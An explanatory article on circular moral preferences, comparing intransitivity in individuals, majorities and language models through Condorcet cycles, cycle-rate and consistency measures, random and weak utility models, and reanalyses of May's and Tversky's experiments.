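# Circular moral preferences in a language model: comparison with individual people or with the majority

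## What it means for moral preferences to be circular, in one person and in a majority

Preferences are circular when a person or a group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits them, because whichever option is put first, another is preferred to it. The Marquis de Condorcet described circular preferences in majority voting in 1785, and psychologists have since looked for them in the choices of individuals. Researchers now also look for them in large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and learn to produce text from the writing of many people.

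A hypothetical hospital has one course of treatment and three patients who need it. Patient A is the youngest, patient B is the sickest, and patient C has waited the longest. Three people each rank the patients. The first cares most about youth and then about sickness, which gives ABC. The second cares most about sickness and then about waiting time, which gives BCA. The third cares most about waiting time and then about youth, which gives CAB.

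All three have respectable reasons. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) evaluated eight simple principles for cases like this, including youngest first, sickest first and the waiting list, and concluded that no single one covers everything that matters morally. They rejected two of these because they thought that waiting lists favour the well-off and invite corruption, and that treating the sickest first ignores how well a patient is likely to do. But other ethicists dispute their positions, according to *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*. So three thoughtful people may well reach three different rankings.

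Now put the patients to them two at a time.

| | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with ranking ABC | A | B | A |
| Person with ranking BCA | B | B | C |
| Person with ranking CAB | A | C | C |
| Majority | A (2 of 3) | B (2 of 3) | C (2 of 3) |

Each answer is a pairwise judgment, in which the respondent sees two options and picks one. A respondent's judgments are transitive if, whenever they pick one option over a second and the second over a third, they also pick the first over the third. All three people's judgments are transitive. For example, the person with the ranking BCA picks B over C and C over A, so transitivity requires them to pick B over A, and the table shows that they do.

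The majority's preferences are circular, because two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Three or more options whose pairwise choices run in a circle form a cycle. When each choice is the majority's, it is a majority cycle, also known as Condorcet's paradox. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* has the same structure, with a third of a large group holding each ranking, so the pattern is not limited to tiny groups. How easily real majorities become circular depends on how people's rankings are distributed. The group in a majority cycle has no best choice, although each person could treat the patient at the top of their own list. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes, someone who starts with any patient and keeps switching to the one the majority prefers soon arrives back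 at the start.

A single person can have a cycle too. A fourth person might judge each pair separately, without ever ranking all three. The obvious difference between A and B is age, so this person picks A. Between B and C it is sickness, so they pick B, and between C and A it is waiting time, so they pick C. Each answer follows a decent principle, and together they reproduce the bottom row of the table, though nobody in the original group gave all three answers.

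Transitivity works the same way for "morally worse" as for "preferred". Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) define it for wrongness in *Do large language models rank moral values?* and illustrate a failure with a model that has to select military targets. The model judges it worse to make civilians watch soldiers die than to wreck an ally's tanks, worse to wreck the tanks than to destroy a religious site, and worse to destroy the site than to make the civilians watch. If u is the degree of wrongness, these answers require u(civilians) > u(tanks) > u(site) > u(civilians), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. Conversely, if a respondent answers every pair and the answers are transitive, there are always numbers that reproduce them. Transitivity therefore tests whether the choices could have come from a ranking, but not whether the ranking is good or whether moral reasons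 played any part in it.

### Counting cycles

Three patients make only one triple, so a respondent either has a cycle or does not. With more options, a respondent's choices can form several cycles, and the cycle rate is the share of triples that are circular. The test by Wasson and colleagues has seven moral principles, which make 21 pairs and 35 triples, so a respondent with 7 circular triples has a cycle rate of 20%.

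Circles can be longer than three, but counting triples still detects them if the respondent has answered every pair. Suppose there is a fourth patient, D, and a respondent picks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. If they pick C over A, then A, B and C form a circle. If they pick A over C, then A, C and D form one. Longer circles break down in the same way.

A cycle rate of 20% is close to what random answers would give. Three two-way questions have eight possible sets of answers. Six of these are rankings of the three options, and the other two are circles, one in each direction. A respondent who tosses a coin on every pair will therefore have a cycle rate of about 25%. The eba package for the statistical language R has a function for such counts. According to R Documentation's *circular*, the function's output includes the number of circular triples, the largest number possible,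 and the number expected from totally random choices.

The largest possible number of circular triples is also well short of all the triples. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method*, gives the formula used by the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith. For n options, the maximum is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. For seven options, that is 14 of the 35 triples, or 40%. Kendall and Babington Smith divided the number of circular triples by this maximum and subtracted the result from 1, so the respondent with 7 circular triples scores 0.5 on their coefficient of consistency and 20% on the cycle rate. When comparing figures from two studies, it is easy to miss that the two measures have different denominators and run in opposite directions. A respondent with no cycles scores 1 on the coefficient and 0% on the cycle rate.

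This assumes that the respondent must pick one of the two options. If ties are allowed, a respondent can be inconsistent in more ways. For example, they might call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but still prefer A to C. Kułakowski extends the older coefficient to cover such cases, but a test that forces a choice avoids them.

A majority also has a cycle rate, calculated by treating its answers as if they came from one respondent. In the hospital example, each of the three people has a cycle rate of zero, so their average is zero. The same nine answers give the majority a cycle rate of 100%, because the only triple is circular.

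### How a language model gives a choice

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words, single characters or numbers. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling method picks one token according to those probabilities, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The same question can therefore get different replies.

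To read a moral choice from a language model's token probabilities, a researcher needs a question that one token can answer. Wasson and colleagues show the model two short situations numbered 1 and 2, ask which is morally worse, and tell it to respond with only a number. They take the probabilities of "1" and "2" before the model has generated any text (the first-token probabilities) and rescale them to add up to 1.

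In the hospital example, with patient A as 1 and patient B as 2, a model might give "1" a probability of 0.60, "2" a probability of 0.30, and other tokens the remaining 0.10. Rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives A 0.67. This is the choice probability of A over B, or how often the respondent picks A when choosing between the two. A user who asks once has about a two-in-three chance of getting A, or is certain to get A if the software always picks the most likely token.

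Another method is to sample many replies and count them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) does this, presenting each pair to the model in both orders and in four wordings. With people, counting is the only method. A researcher has to ask the same person repeatedly and estimate the probability from the replies.

Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.67. Its most frequent answers form a cycle. These probabilities match the shares in the group of three people, none of whom has circular preferences. They would fit the fourth person, who judged each pair separately, equally well if that person departed from their usual answer one time in three. The probabilities alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the model resembles the group or the fourth person.

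### Which human figure belongs beside a model's cycle

When a model's choices form a cycle, we can compare them with how often individual respondents' choices do the same, or with the choices of a pooled population. These comparisons can give different results. In the hospital example, the model's cycle is a fault that none of the three people shares, but it exactly matches the preferences of their majority.

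Before the work on cycles, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) asked in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* whether GPT-4, then a leading model, was one individual whose answers vary somewhat, or whether its probabilities described a population from which each reply draws one member. They found published work making each assumption, and they used both in their own experiments.

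Chawla and colleagues favour comparing a model to a population. Models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators, who may judge the same comparison by different standards. A model might therefore hold several preference orderings that are each consistent but become circular when combined. They call this a "parliament of thoughts". The opposite view appears in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), which compares how people and a model interpret words such as "only" and "even". On this view, the variation between runs of one model is noise around a single fixed judgment, whereas the variation between people comes from real differences in how they read the sentence. Sampling a model a hundred times would then be nothing like asking a hundred people. Both views may well be right about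 different questions, since a model could have one firm answer about the meaning of a word and several competing answers to a moral question about a patient.

Even someone who settles on the population still has to decide what "pooled" means, and there are at least three candidates.

The most familiar way to combine people's preferences is to take the majority on each pair of options. This records only which option wins, so a 51 to 49 vote counts as much as a unanimous one. A population's preferences are circular when these majority preferences form a cycle.

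A researcher can also keep the proportions themselves, of 67% for A over B, 67% for B over C and 67% for C over A. Similarly, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 real-life moral dilemmas, each with a distribution of human verdicts, and compared these distributions with those of models' verdicts. The choice between majorities and proportions can change the result. A model that chose the majority's option with a probability of 0.99 on each of the three hospital pairs would agree with every majority but still be far from the proportions, because a third of the people choose the other option on each pair.

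The remaining candidate is the average rating. Suppose each of the three people scores every patient's claim to the treatment from 0 to 10, giving higher scores to the patients they rank higher.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with ranking ABC | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Person with ranking BCA | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Person with ranking CAB | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 5.3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The averages put C first, A second and B last. Averages cannot form a circle, whatever scores people give, because if A's average is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's. Here the averages put C ahead of B, even though two people out of three prefer B to C.

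The same is true of any method that reduces each option to one number. The Borda count, a voting rule from Condorcet's time, gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. In the hospital each patient gets six points, so the majority cycle shows up as a three-way tie. The related Borda score is an option's average share of wins against all the others. Each patient wins two thirds of the votes against one rival and one third against the other, so all three score one half.

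Averaging ratings requires a 9 to mean the same thing whoever gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the main challenge for any method that adds up grades, since some people are tougher graders than others. Suppose the person with the ranking CAB is a tough grader and halves every score. The averages become 4.7 for A, 4.8 for B and 4.5 for C, and the order reverses from CAB to BAC. Each person still ranks the patients in the same order, so the majority preference between each pair is unchanged.

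Ratings are nonetheless a common way to compare models with people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) discusses a well-known case, in which Dillion and colleagues (2023) compared a model's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with human ratings. This kind of comparison cannot reveal a cycle in the model or in the human averages, because it uses only one model rating and one average human rating for each scenario.

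## How consistent individuals can form a circular majority

In the hospital example, a different pair of people forms each majority. The people with the rankings ABC and CAB prefer A to B, those with ABC and BCA prefer B to C, and those with BCA and CAB prefer C to A. No consistent person could belong to all three majorities, because that person's own preferences would be circular.

Suppose most members of a group prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Any two of these majorities share at least one member, since each contains more than half of the group. So at least one person prefers both A to B and B to C. If that person is consistent, they also prefer A to C, which puts them in the minority on that pair.

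In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit show how such a cycle can arise in one person's choices. Someone who knows nothing about computers wants to buy one and decides to follow the majority of several consumer magazines. Each magazine ranks the models consistently, but most put A above B, most put B above C, and most put C above A, so the buyer's choices are circular.

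In *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953), David McGarvey proved that consistent voters can produce any pattern of majority results between pairs of options. For any number of options and any choice of winner in each pair, there is a group of voters, each with a ranking of the options, whose majority votes give exactly those results.

The proof constructs the group by adding two voters for each pair of options. Suppose A should beat B, and the other options are C and D. One new voter ranks the options ABCD and the other ranks them DCAB. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. The next two voters decide the next pair in the same way, and their votes on A and B cancel. For the three patients, this method produces two voters with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which makes two copies of the original hospital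 group.

Whatever answers a language model gave on the 21 pairs in the test by Wasson and colleagues, 42 people with consistent rankings could give the same answers by majority, with each vote split 22 to 20. This is true even if the model's answers contain 14 circular triples, the maximum possible. We therefore can't tell from a majority cycle alone whether any individual's preferences are circular.

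However, if the majorities are large enough, some individuals must have circular preferences. A consistent person agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a circle, so in a group of consistent people the three percentages add up to at most 200. The hospital's three majorities of two thirds add up to exactly this limit. If 80% preferred A to B, 80% preferred B to C and 80% preferred C to A, the total would be 240, and at least 40% of the group would have to have circular preferences.

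### Disagreements that cannot produce a cycle

Some kinds of disagreement never lead to a majority cycle. The best-known condition that rules out a cycle comes from the economist Duncan Black, who studied committee votes in the 1940s. It is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line and each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

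Suppose the hospital has to decide how much a patient's age should matter. It can ignore age, use it only to break ties, or always treat the youngest first. Someone who wants to ignore age would probably prefer tie-breaking to youngest first, and someone who wants to treat the youngest first would prefer tie-breaking to ignoring age. People who most prefer tie-breaking may rank the other two either way. Opinions can therefore differ widely without anyone ranking tie-breaking last.

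Because nobody ranks tie-breaking last, the majority's preferences cannot form a cycle. Suppose a majority prefers ignoring age to tie-breaking. Everyone in that majority must put youngest first at the bottom, so they also prefer ignoring age to youngest first. A cycle would need a majority with the opposite preference. The same argument applies if ignoring age and youngest first are swapped.

With more options on the line and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Against any option to its right, it gets the votes of the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further left, who together are more than half of the voters. The same argument, with left and right swapped, applies to any option to its left.

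The condition fails if some people think age is either a proper reason or not a reason at all, and therefore rank using it as a tie-breaker last. One such person can be enough. Suppose one person ranks ignoring age first, then tie-breaking, then youngest first; a second ranks tie-breaking first, then youngest first, then ignoring age; and a third ranks youngest first at the top, then ignoring age, then tie-breaking. Two of the three prefer ignoring age to tie-breaking, two prefer tie-breaking to youngest first, and two prefer youngest first to ignoring age, so the majority preferences form a circle.

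A condition that one dissenter can break looks too strict for real populations to meet, but weaker conditions also prevent cycles. *Behavioural social choice*, by Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, reports that survey and ballot data satisfied some of these weaker conditions, or came close. They can work partly because two people with opposite rankings cancel each other out on every pair, so only the remaining people affect the result. The book also argues that theorems based on strict conditions show what can't be ruled out in every possible case, but give little idea of how likely a cycle is.

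Preferences seem likely to be single-peaked on moral questions about how far to take a single principle. This is less likely for the choice between patients A, B and C, since ranking them by age, by sickness and by waiting time gives three different orders.

### How likely a cycle is if every ranking is equally common

Theorists have often calculated the chance of a majority cycle by assuming that every ranking is equally likely. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters can have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle arises only if one voter holds ABC, another BCA and the third CAB, or if they hold the three reverse rankings. Each set of rankings can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

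The chance of a circular majority rises towards about 8.8% as the number of voters grows (the exact limit is 1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3)). This is lower than the coin-tossing respondent's 25% because the three majority votes are not independent. Each voter ranks all three options, and two thirds of those who prefer A to B also prefer A to C, which makes a circle less likely.

Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, report lower estimates of around 5% if people may rank options as equal. They also note that, under the equal-likelihood assumption, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. However, the expected share of circular triples stays at 8.8%, because each triple's chance of being circular does not change. With seven options, that is an average of about 3 circular triples out of 35.

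Regenwetter and colleagues call the equal-likelihood assumption a knife edge. If all rankings are equally common in a population, exactly half the population prefers A to B, and the same holds for every other pair. In a random sample with an odd number of voters, one side must win each vote, but chance decides which. A larger sample does not change this, because the population has no majority on any pair.

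If 51% of the population prefers A to B, most people in a random sample of 101 will still prefer B about 42% of the time, but in a sample of 100,001 this almost never happens. If the population has a majority on every pair, however slight, a large enough sample will almost certainly have the same majorities. As the sample grows, the chance of a cycle therefore falls towards zero if the population's majorities are transitive and rises towards 100% if they are circular. It can settle at 8.8% only if the ties are exact.

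We have no reason to expect exact ties in moral opinion, so 8.8% is a poor forecast of how often a real population's moral majorities would be circular. Election surveys also suggest a much lower rate, since Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman found that samples from such surveys rarely contained a majority cycle.

### Three people and a theory that none of them follows

A majority cycle can also mislead a researcher about how people choose. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with an invented experiment on three gambles. Gamble A has a 90% chance of paying $73 and otherwise pays $90.50. Gamble B has an 85% chance of paying $20 and otherwise pays $385. Gamble C has an 85% chance of paying $65 and otherwise pays $130. All three pay $74.75 on average.

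The three participants all follow cumulative prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In this theory, people give small chances too much weight, and a prize twice as large feels less than twice as good. A chance p gets the weight w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), and a prize of x dollars has the value x^α. A gamble with chance p of the larger prize is worth (1 − w(p)) × (smaller prize)^α + w(p) × (larger prize)^α. The numbers γ and α, both between 0 and 1, differ from person to person.

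For the third participant, γ is 0.67, so the 15% chance of winning $385 in gamble B gets a weight of about 0.22. α is 0.50, so the value of a prize is its square root. Gamble B is therefore worth 0.78 × √20 + 0.22 × √385, or about 7.80. The other values are calculated the same way.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person (γ = 0.32, α = 0.98) | 69.37 | 69.00 | 68.83 | ABC |
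| Second person (γ = 0.56, α = 0.97) | 67.06 | 87.90 | 69.95 | BCA |
| Third person (γ = 0.67, α = 0.50) | 8.71 | 7.80 | 8.80 | CAB |

These rankings have the same pattern as the hospital rankings, so the majority choices form the same circle. Because cumulative prospect theory gives each gamble a single value, it cannot produce a circle. A researcher who saw only the majority choices would conclude that the theory is wrong about at least one pair.

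A rival theory, the priority heuristic, gets all three right. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed it in 2006 as a rule of thumb with up to three steps. People first compare the smaller prizes of the two gambles, and take the gamble where this prize is higher if the gap is at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, with that tenth rounded to a convenient number such as 10, 20 or 50. If the gap is too small, they compare the chances of getting the smaller prize, and a difference of at least ten percentage points decides the choice. Otherwise they take the gamble with the larger top prize.

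The smaller prizes in A and B differ by $53, which is above the $50 threshold, so the heuristic picks A. In B and C they differ by only $45 and the chances are equal, so it picks B for its higher top prize of $385. In C and A they differ by $8, which is below the $10 threshold for that pair, and the chances differ by only five points, so it picks C for its higher top prize. The heuristic matches every majority choice, but each of the three participants departs from it on one pair.

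The circle here is an aggregation artifact, a pattern that appears in the pooled data but in none of its parts. Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021) warn in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences* that replications, large samples and high-quality data cannot detect or repair such artifacts. In the gamble example, if three million people were split equally among the rankings, the majority on each pair would still be two thirds, and the heuristic would still fit the majorities perfectly.

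The data are invented, so the example shows only that such a mistake is possible. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that well-known studies of individual choice have relied on majority answers, but they think it is too early to tell how many findings are artifacts.

Consistent individuals are less likely to explain an inconsistent majority when the majorities are large. In *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang re-examined the figures from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory. In one pair of problems, 82% made one choice and 83% made another, and the two choices together contradict the standard theory of rational choice. At least 65% of people must have made both choices and so contradicted the theory individually. But the case for prospect theory rested on 12 such effects, and given the percentages, nobody may have shown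 all 12.

### May's marriage partners

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May argued that circular preferences are to be expected when people judge by several criteria at once. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. We can examine their answers both for each student and for the majority.

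| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

According to *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004), the students saw only two partners at a time, on different occasions, and could not answer that they were indifferent. Seventeen of them (27%) gave circular answers, all choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

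May thought these students were choosing whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. On this account, each student was following a majority vote among the three criteria.

May's explanation is much more convincing than coin tossing, because all 17 circles ran in the same direction. Some later writers blamed the circles on the lack of an option to express indifference, since an indifferent student has to pick somehow and may produce a circle by accident. The rate of 27% is close to the 25% expected from coin tosses, but accidental circles should run in both directions about equally often. The chance that all 17 would run the same way is about 1 in 65,000.

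The other 45 students had transitive preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that 21 of them ranked the partners from most to least intelligent, which gives the order ABC. These 21 and the 17 circular students all chose A over B and B over C, so a majority of the class, at least 38 of 62, had both preferences.

The 17 students with circular preferences chose C over A, and another 21 chose A over C, so the majority vote between the two depends on the remaining 24. If at least 15 of them chose C, the class had a majority cycle. If exactly 14 did, C and A tied, and if 13 or fewer did, the majority ranking was ABC.

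Neither result would describe the students well. A majority cycle would match 17 students and misrepresent the other 45. The ranking ABC would match 21 and hide the fact that some students had circular preferences. May's evidence that individuals can have circular preferences comes from the 17 students' own answers, which the majority vote could not have revealed.

Each student compared each pair only once, so some of the 17 might have answered differently on another day. In a later experiment, reported in *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. Models that assumed transitive preferences fit their choices better than models that allowed circular ones.

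## How to tell whether one person's varying choices are transitive

People often change their answer when they are asked the same question again, even a serious moral one. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed more than 400 people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in each of three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time. Their answers were steadiest when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same patient, and less steady when the facts were evenly split.

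When a researcher adds up one person's answers from many occasions, the totals can form a circle even if the person was consistent on every occasion. In the same way, a majority's preferences can be circular even if no individual voter's are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student called Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the business library (B) 20 times out of 30, B over the coffee shop (C) 20 times out of 30, and C over A 20 times out of 30. Jim begins to doubt that she is rational.

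She explains that she always picks the place closer to where she teaches that day. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni centre, so the order from nearest to farthest is ABC. On Wednesdays she teaches next to the library, and the order is BCA. On Fridays she teaches across the street from the coffee shop, and the order is CAB. The three people in the hospital example have these same rankings, so her totals match that group's two-thirds majorities. A doctor choosing between patients A, B and C could produce the same totals if youth seemed most important on some days, sickness on others and waiting time on the rest.

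### Mistakes or changing preferences

One person's answers to the same question can vary because the person makes mistakes or because their preferences change. Each explanation leads to a different test of transitivity.

If a person has one fixed ranking and picks the lower-ranked option less than half the time on every pair, their most frequent answers reveal the ranking. The weak utility model is the hypothesis that a respondent's most frequent answers on all pairs fit one ranking. It is also called weak stochastic transitivity. Formally, for any three options A, B and C, if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 0.5, then P(A over C) is also at least 0.5. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) applies this test and others to language models. Jim's adviser fails the test because her most frequent answers form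 a circle.

The random utility model is the hypothesis that every choice follows some transitive ranking without error, though the ranking may differ between occasions. P(A over B) is then the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. The adviser's choices fit this model perfectly. She uses each of her three rankings a third of the time, and two of them put A above B, so P(A over B) is two thirds.

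### The triangle inequality

Jim knew that his adviser wasn't being irrational only because she told him her three rankings. A researcher usually has only the choice probabilities and has to work out whether any mixture of rankings could have produced them.

Take a single ranking. Score 1 point if it puts A above B, add 1 if it puts B above C, and subtract 1 if it puts A above C. The score could be 2 only if A were above B and B above C without A being above C, which no ranking allows, so it is at most 1. An average of such scores is also at most 1. So however often a person uses each ranking,

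P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. It is equivalent to the 200% limit in the previous section, because P(A over C) is 1 minus P(C over A). The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1.

Jim had considered switching to the adviser of another student, Bob. Bob's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The adviser's most frequent answers fit the ranking ABC, so he passes the weak utility model. But 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. If he always chose the nearer place, he would pick A over C at least 80% of the time, wherever he taught. Jim should therefore have been suspicious of Bob's adviser instead of his own.

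Three options give two triangle inequalities, one for each direction in which a circle can run. Five options have ten triples and therefore 20 inequalities. With up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy all the inequalities fit the random utility model. With six or more, the random utility model has further conditions, so a respondent's choice probabilities could satisfy every triangle inequality and still not fit it.

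Neither model implies the other, as these two respondents show.

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak utility model | Random utility model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Passes: the most frequent answers fit ABC | Fails: 1 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fails: the most frequent answers form a circle | Passes: 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 |

The respondent in the top row might have the ranking ABC and make mistakes only when choosing between A and C. Changing preferences can't explain these answers, since anyone who always prefers A to B and B to C must also always prefer A to C. If P(A over C) falls to 0.5, the sum rises to 1.5. The respondent then chooses A and C equally often, and the other two answers still fit ABC. However, the formal condition rejects this case because it treats an exact tie as equal value.

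The respondent in the bottom row could use the adviser's three rankings for 80% of choices and the three reverse rankings for the other 20%, with the rankings in each set used equally often. The respondent would then choose A over B 60% of the time (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6), and would choose B over C and C over A just as often.

The same answers can therefore count as transitive or not, depending on what we think makes them vary. In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober recommend abandoning the weak utility model as a test of individuals, because it wrongly classifies people like Jim's adviser as intransitive. But the random utility model makes the same mistake with people who have one ranking and are careless about one pair.

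### Why a count of cycles can mislead

It would be simpler to count how many triples are circular, but a consistent person who makes mistakes will produce some circular triples by accident. Suppose someone has the ranking ABC and picks the wrong option on each pair with probability e, independently of the other pairs. They can produce a circle in two ways:

- They choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This takes one mistake, on A and C, and has probability e(1 − e)².
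- They choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. This takes mistakes on the other two pairs and has probability e²(1 − e).

The total is e(1 − e) × [(1 − e) + e], which simplifies to e(1 − e). An error rate of 10% makes 9% of triples circular, and an error rate of 50% makes 25% circular, the same as tossing a coin. If the changed answers about kidney patients were all mistakes, made at rates between 6% and 20%, people with perfectly consistent preferences would still give circular answers in roughly 6–16% of triples.

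Changing preferences can produce even more circles. If Jim combined three of his adviser's answers from unrelated days, they would form a circle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one in three. She would seem less consistent than someone tossing a coin, although each of her choices followed her ranking for that day.

The direction of the circles helps only somewhat, because mistakes by people with a transitive ranking can also produce circles that mostly run one way. With an error rate of 10%, circles in one direction are nine times as common as circles in the other, and if all the mistakes are on the choice between A and C, every circle runs the same way. May's 17 circular students all had circles in the same direction, so they can't have been choosing at random, but they could conceivably have ranked the options ABC and chosen C over A by mistake. In that case, 17 of the 38 students who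 chose A over B and B over C (45%) made that mistake, while making hardly any on the other pairs. Regenwetter and colleagues consider theories that require error rates close to 50% unsatisfying, and May's own explanation, that students chose whichever option was better on most of the three criteria, doesn't require any mistakes.

A single answer can also greatly change the number of circular triples. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone whose choices among 102 options fit a ranking except on one pair. If the two options are two places apart in the ranking, the exception creates one circular triple. If they are the top and bottom options, it creates 100, one for each option in between. With seven options, as in the test by Wasson and colleagues, one exception can make between zero and five of the 35 triples circular.

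Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, found that a similar problem had affected real results. In an earlier study, 30 people each made 200 choices between lotteries, and 18 of them were classified as intransitive using an index. Brown and colleagues compared how well different models explained each person's choices. A model that allows circular preferences was best for only seven people. Two transitive models, random utility and weak utility, were best for six and eight people respectively, and the evidence on the other nine was too weak to decide. One person's choices fitted neither transitive model, although their index barely reached the 0.30 cut-off for intransitivity, while another person's choices fitted the random utility model well despite an index of 0.42.

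### Tversky's gambles

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) contains the best-known evidence that individuals have circular preferences. Tversky used five gambles, labelled a to e, in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Students saw each chance as a slice of a disc, without a number, so neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart except by their prizes.

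Tversky expected some students to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, and between gambles far apart by the chance of winning. They would then choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a. He gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers tended towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between the two gambles in every pair 20 times.

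Six of the eight students violated the weak utility model, and the violations were statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test. One student described the strategy almost exactly as Tversky had predicted it. When asked whether it could lead to circular preferences, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Tversky's statistical test was flawed, however. He compared his results with a standard chi-square distribution, which doesn't apply when a hypothesis consists of inequalities and the best-fitting probabilities lie on the boundary of what it allows. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one of the violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 by Myung,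 Karabatsos and Iverson again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but it did not include the random utility model in its comparison.

When Regenwetter and colleagues tested that model on Tversky's data, six of the eight students broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one student's violations were statistically significant. The first student's usual choices formed a circle, yet switching between rankings could produce nearly the same percentages. This student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, d over e 85%, and e over a 85%, for a total of 410%. A ranking that starts anywhere on the circle and follows it round agrees with four of these five preferences, and no ranking agrees with all five. A person who switched between rankings could therefore reach a total of at most 400%. With 20 choices per pair, chance can easily account for the difference.

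Tversky selected students who seemed prone to circular preferences, which was reasonable because he wanted to know whether such preferences could occur at all. His results are therefore weak evidence of how common they are. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not selected, using modern equivalents of Tversky's gambles, a set of gambles with equal average payoffs, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only one student violated the random utility model significantly, and did so on both sets of money gambles. That student had 29 circular triples out of 200 on the updated Tversky gambles. Another student had 49 out of 200 on the equal-payoff gambles, about as many as coin tossing would produce, yet satisfied every triangle inequality.

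A test that rarely rejects a model may be weak. To check this, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 respondents with choice probabilities picked at random from those that break the model, and the test rejected the model for 77% of them. It would probably do so less often for people whose probabilities were just outside the model's limits, which might include someone with circular preferences and a high error rate. Still, according to *Risky decision making*, two other attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern also failed.

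### Patterns that the totals hide

Regenwetter and colleagues also tested the random utility model on 107 data sets, including May's, that pooled the choices of many people. Twelve violated the model, four of them by a statistically significant margin. Even if the model were true of all 107, a test at the 5% level could be expected to reject up to about five by chance, so these four give no reason to doubt it.

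These results are weaker evidence about individuals than the number of data sets suggests, because pooling people's choices can hide circular preferences as well as create them. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum gives an example in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (2020). A third of a group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Another third has the opposite preference in each pair, and the rest rank A first, B second, and C third. In the totals, two thirds choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose A over C. These totals satisfy both models, although two thirds of the group have circular preferences.

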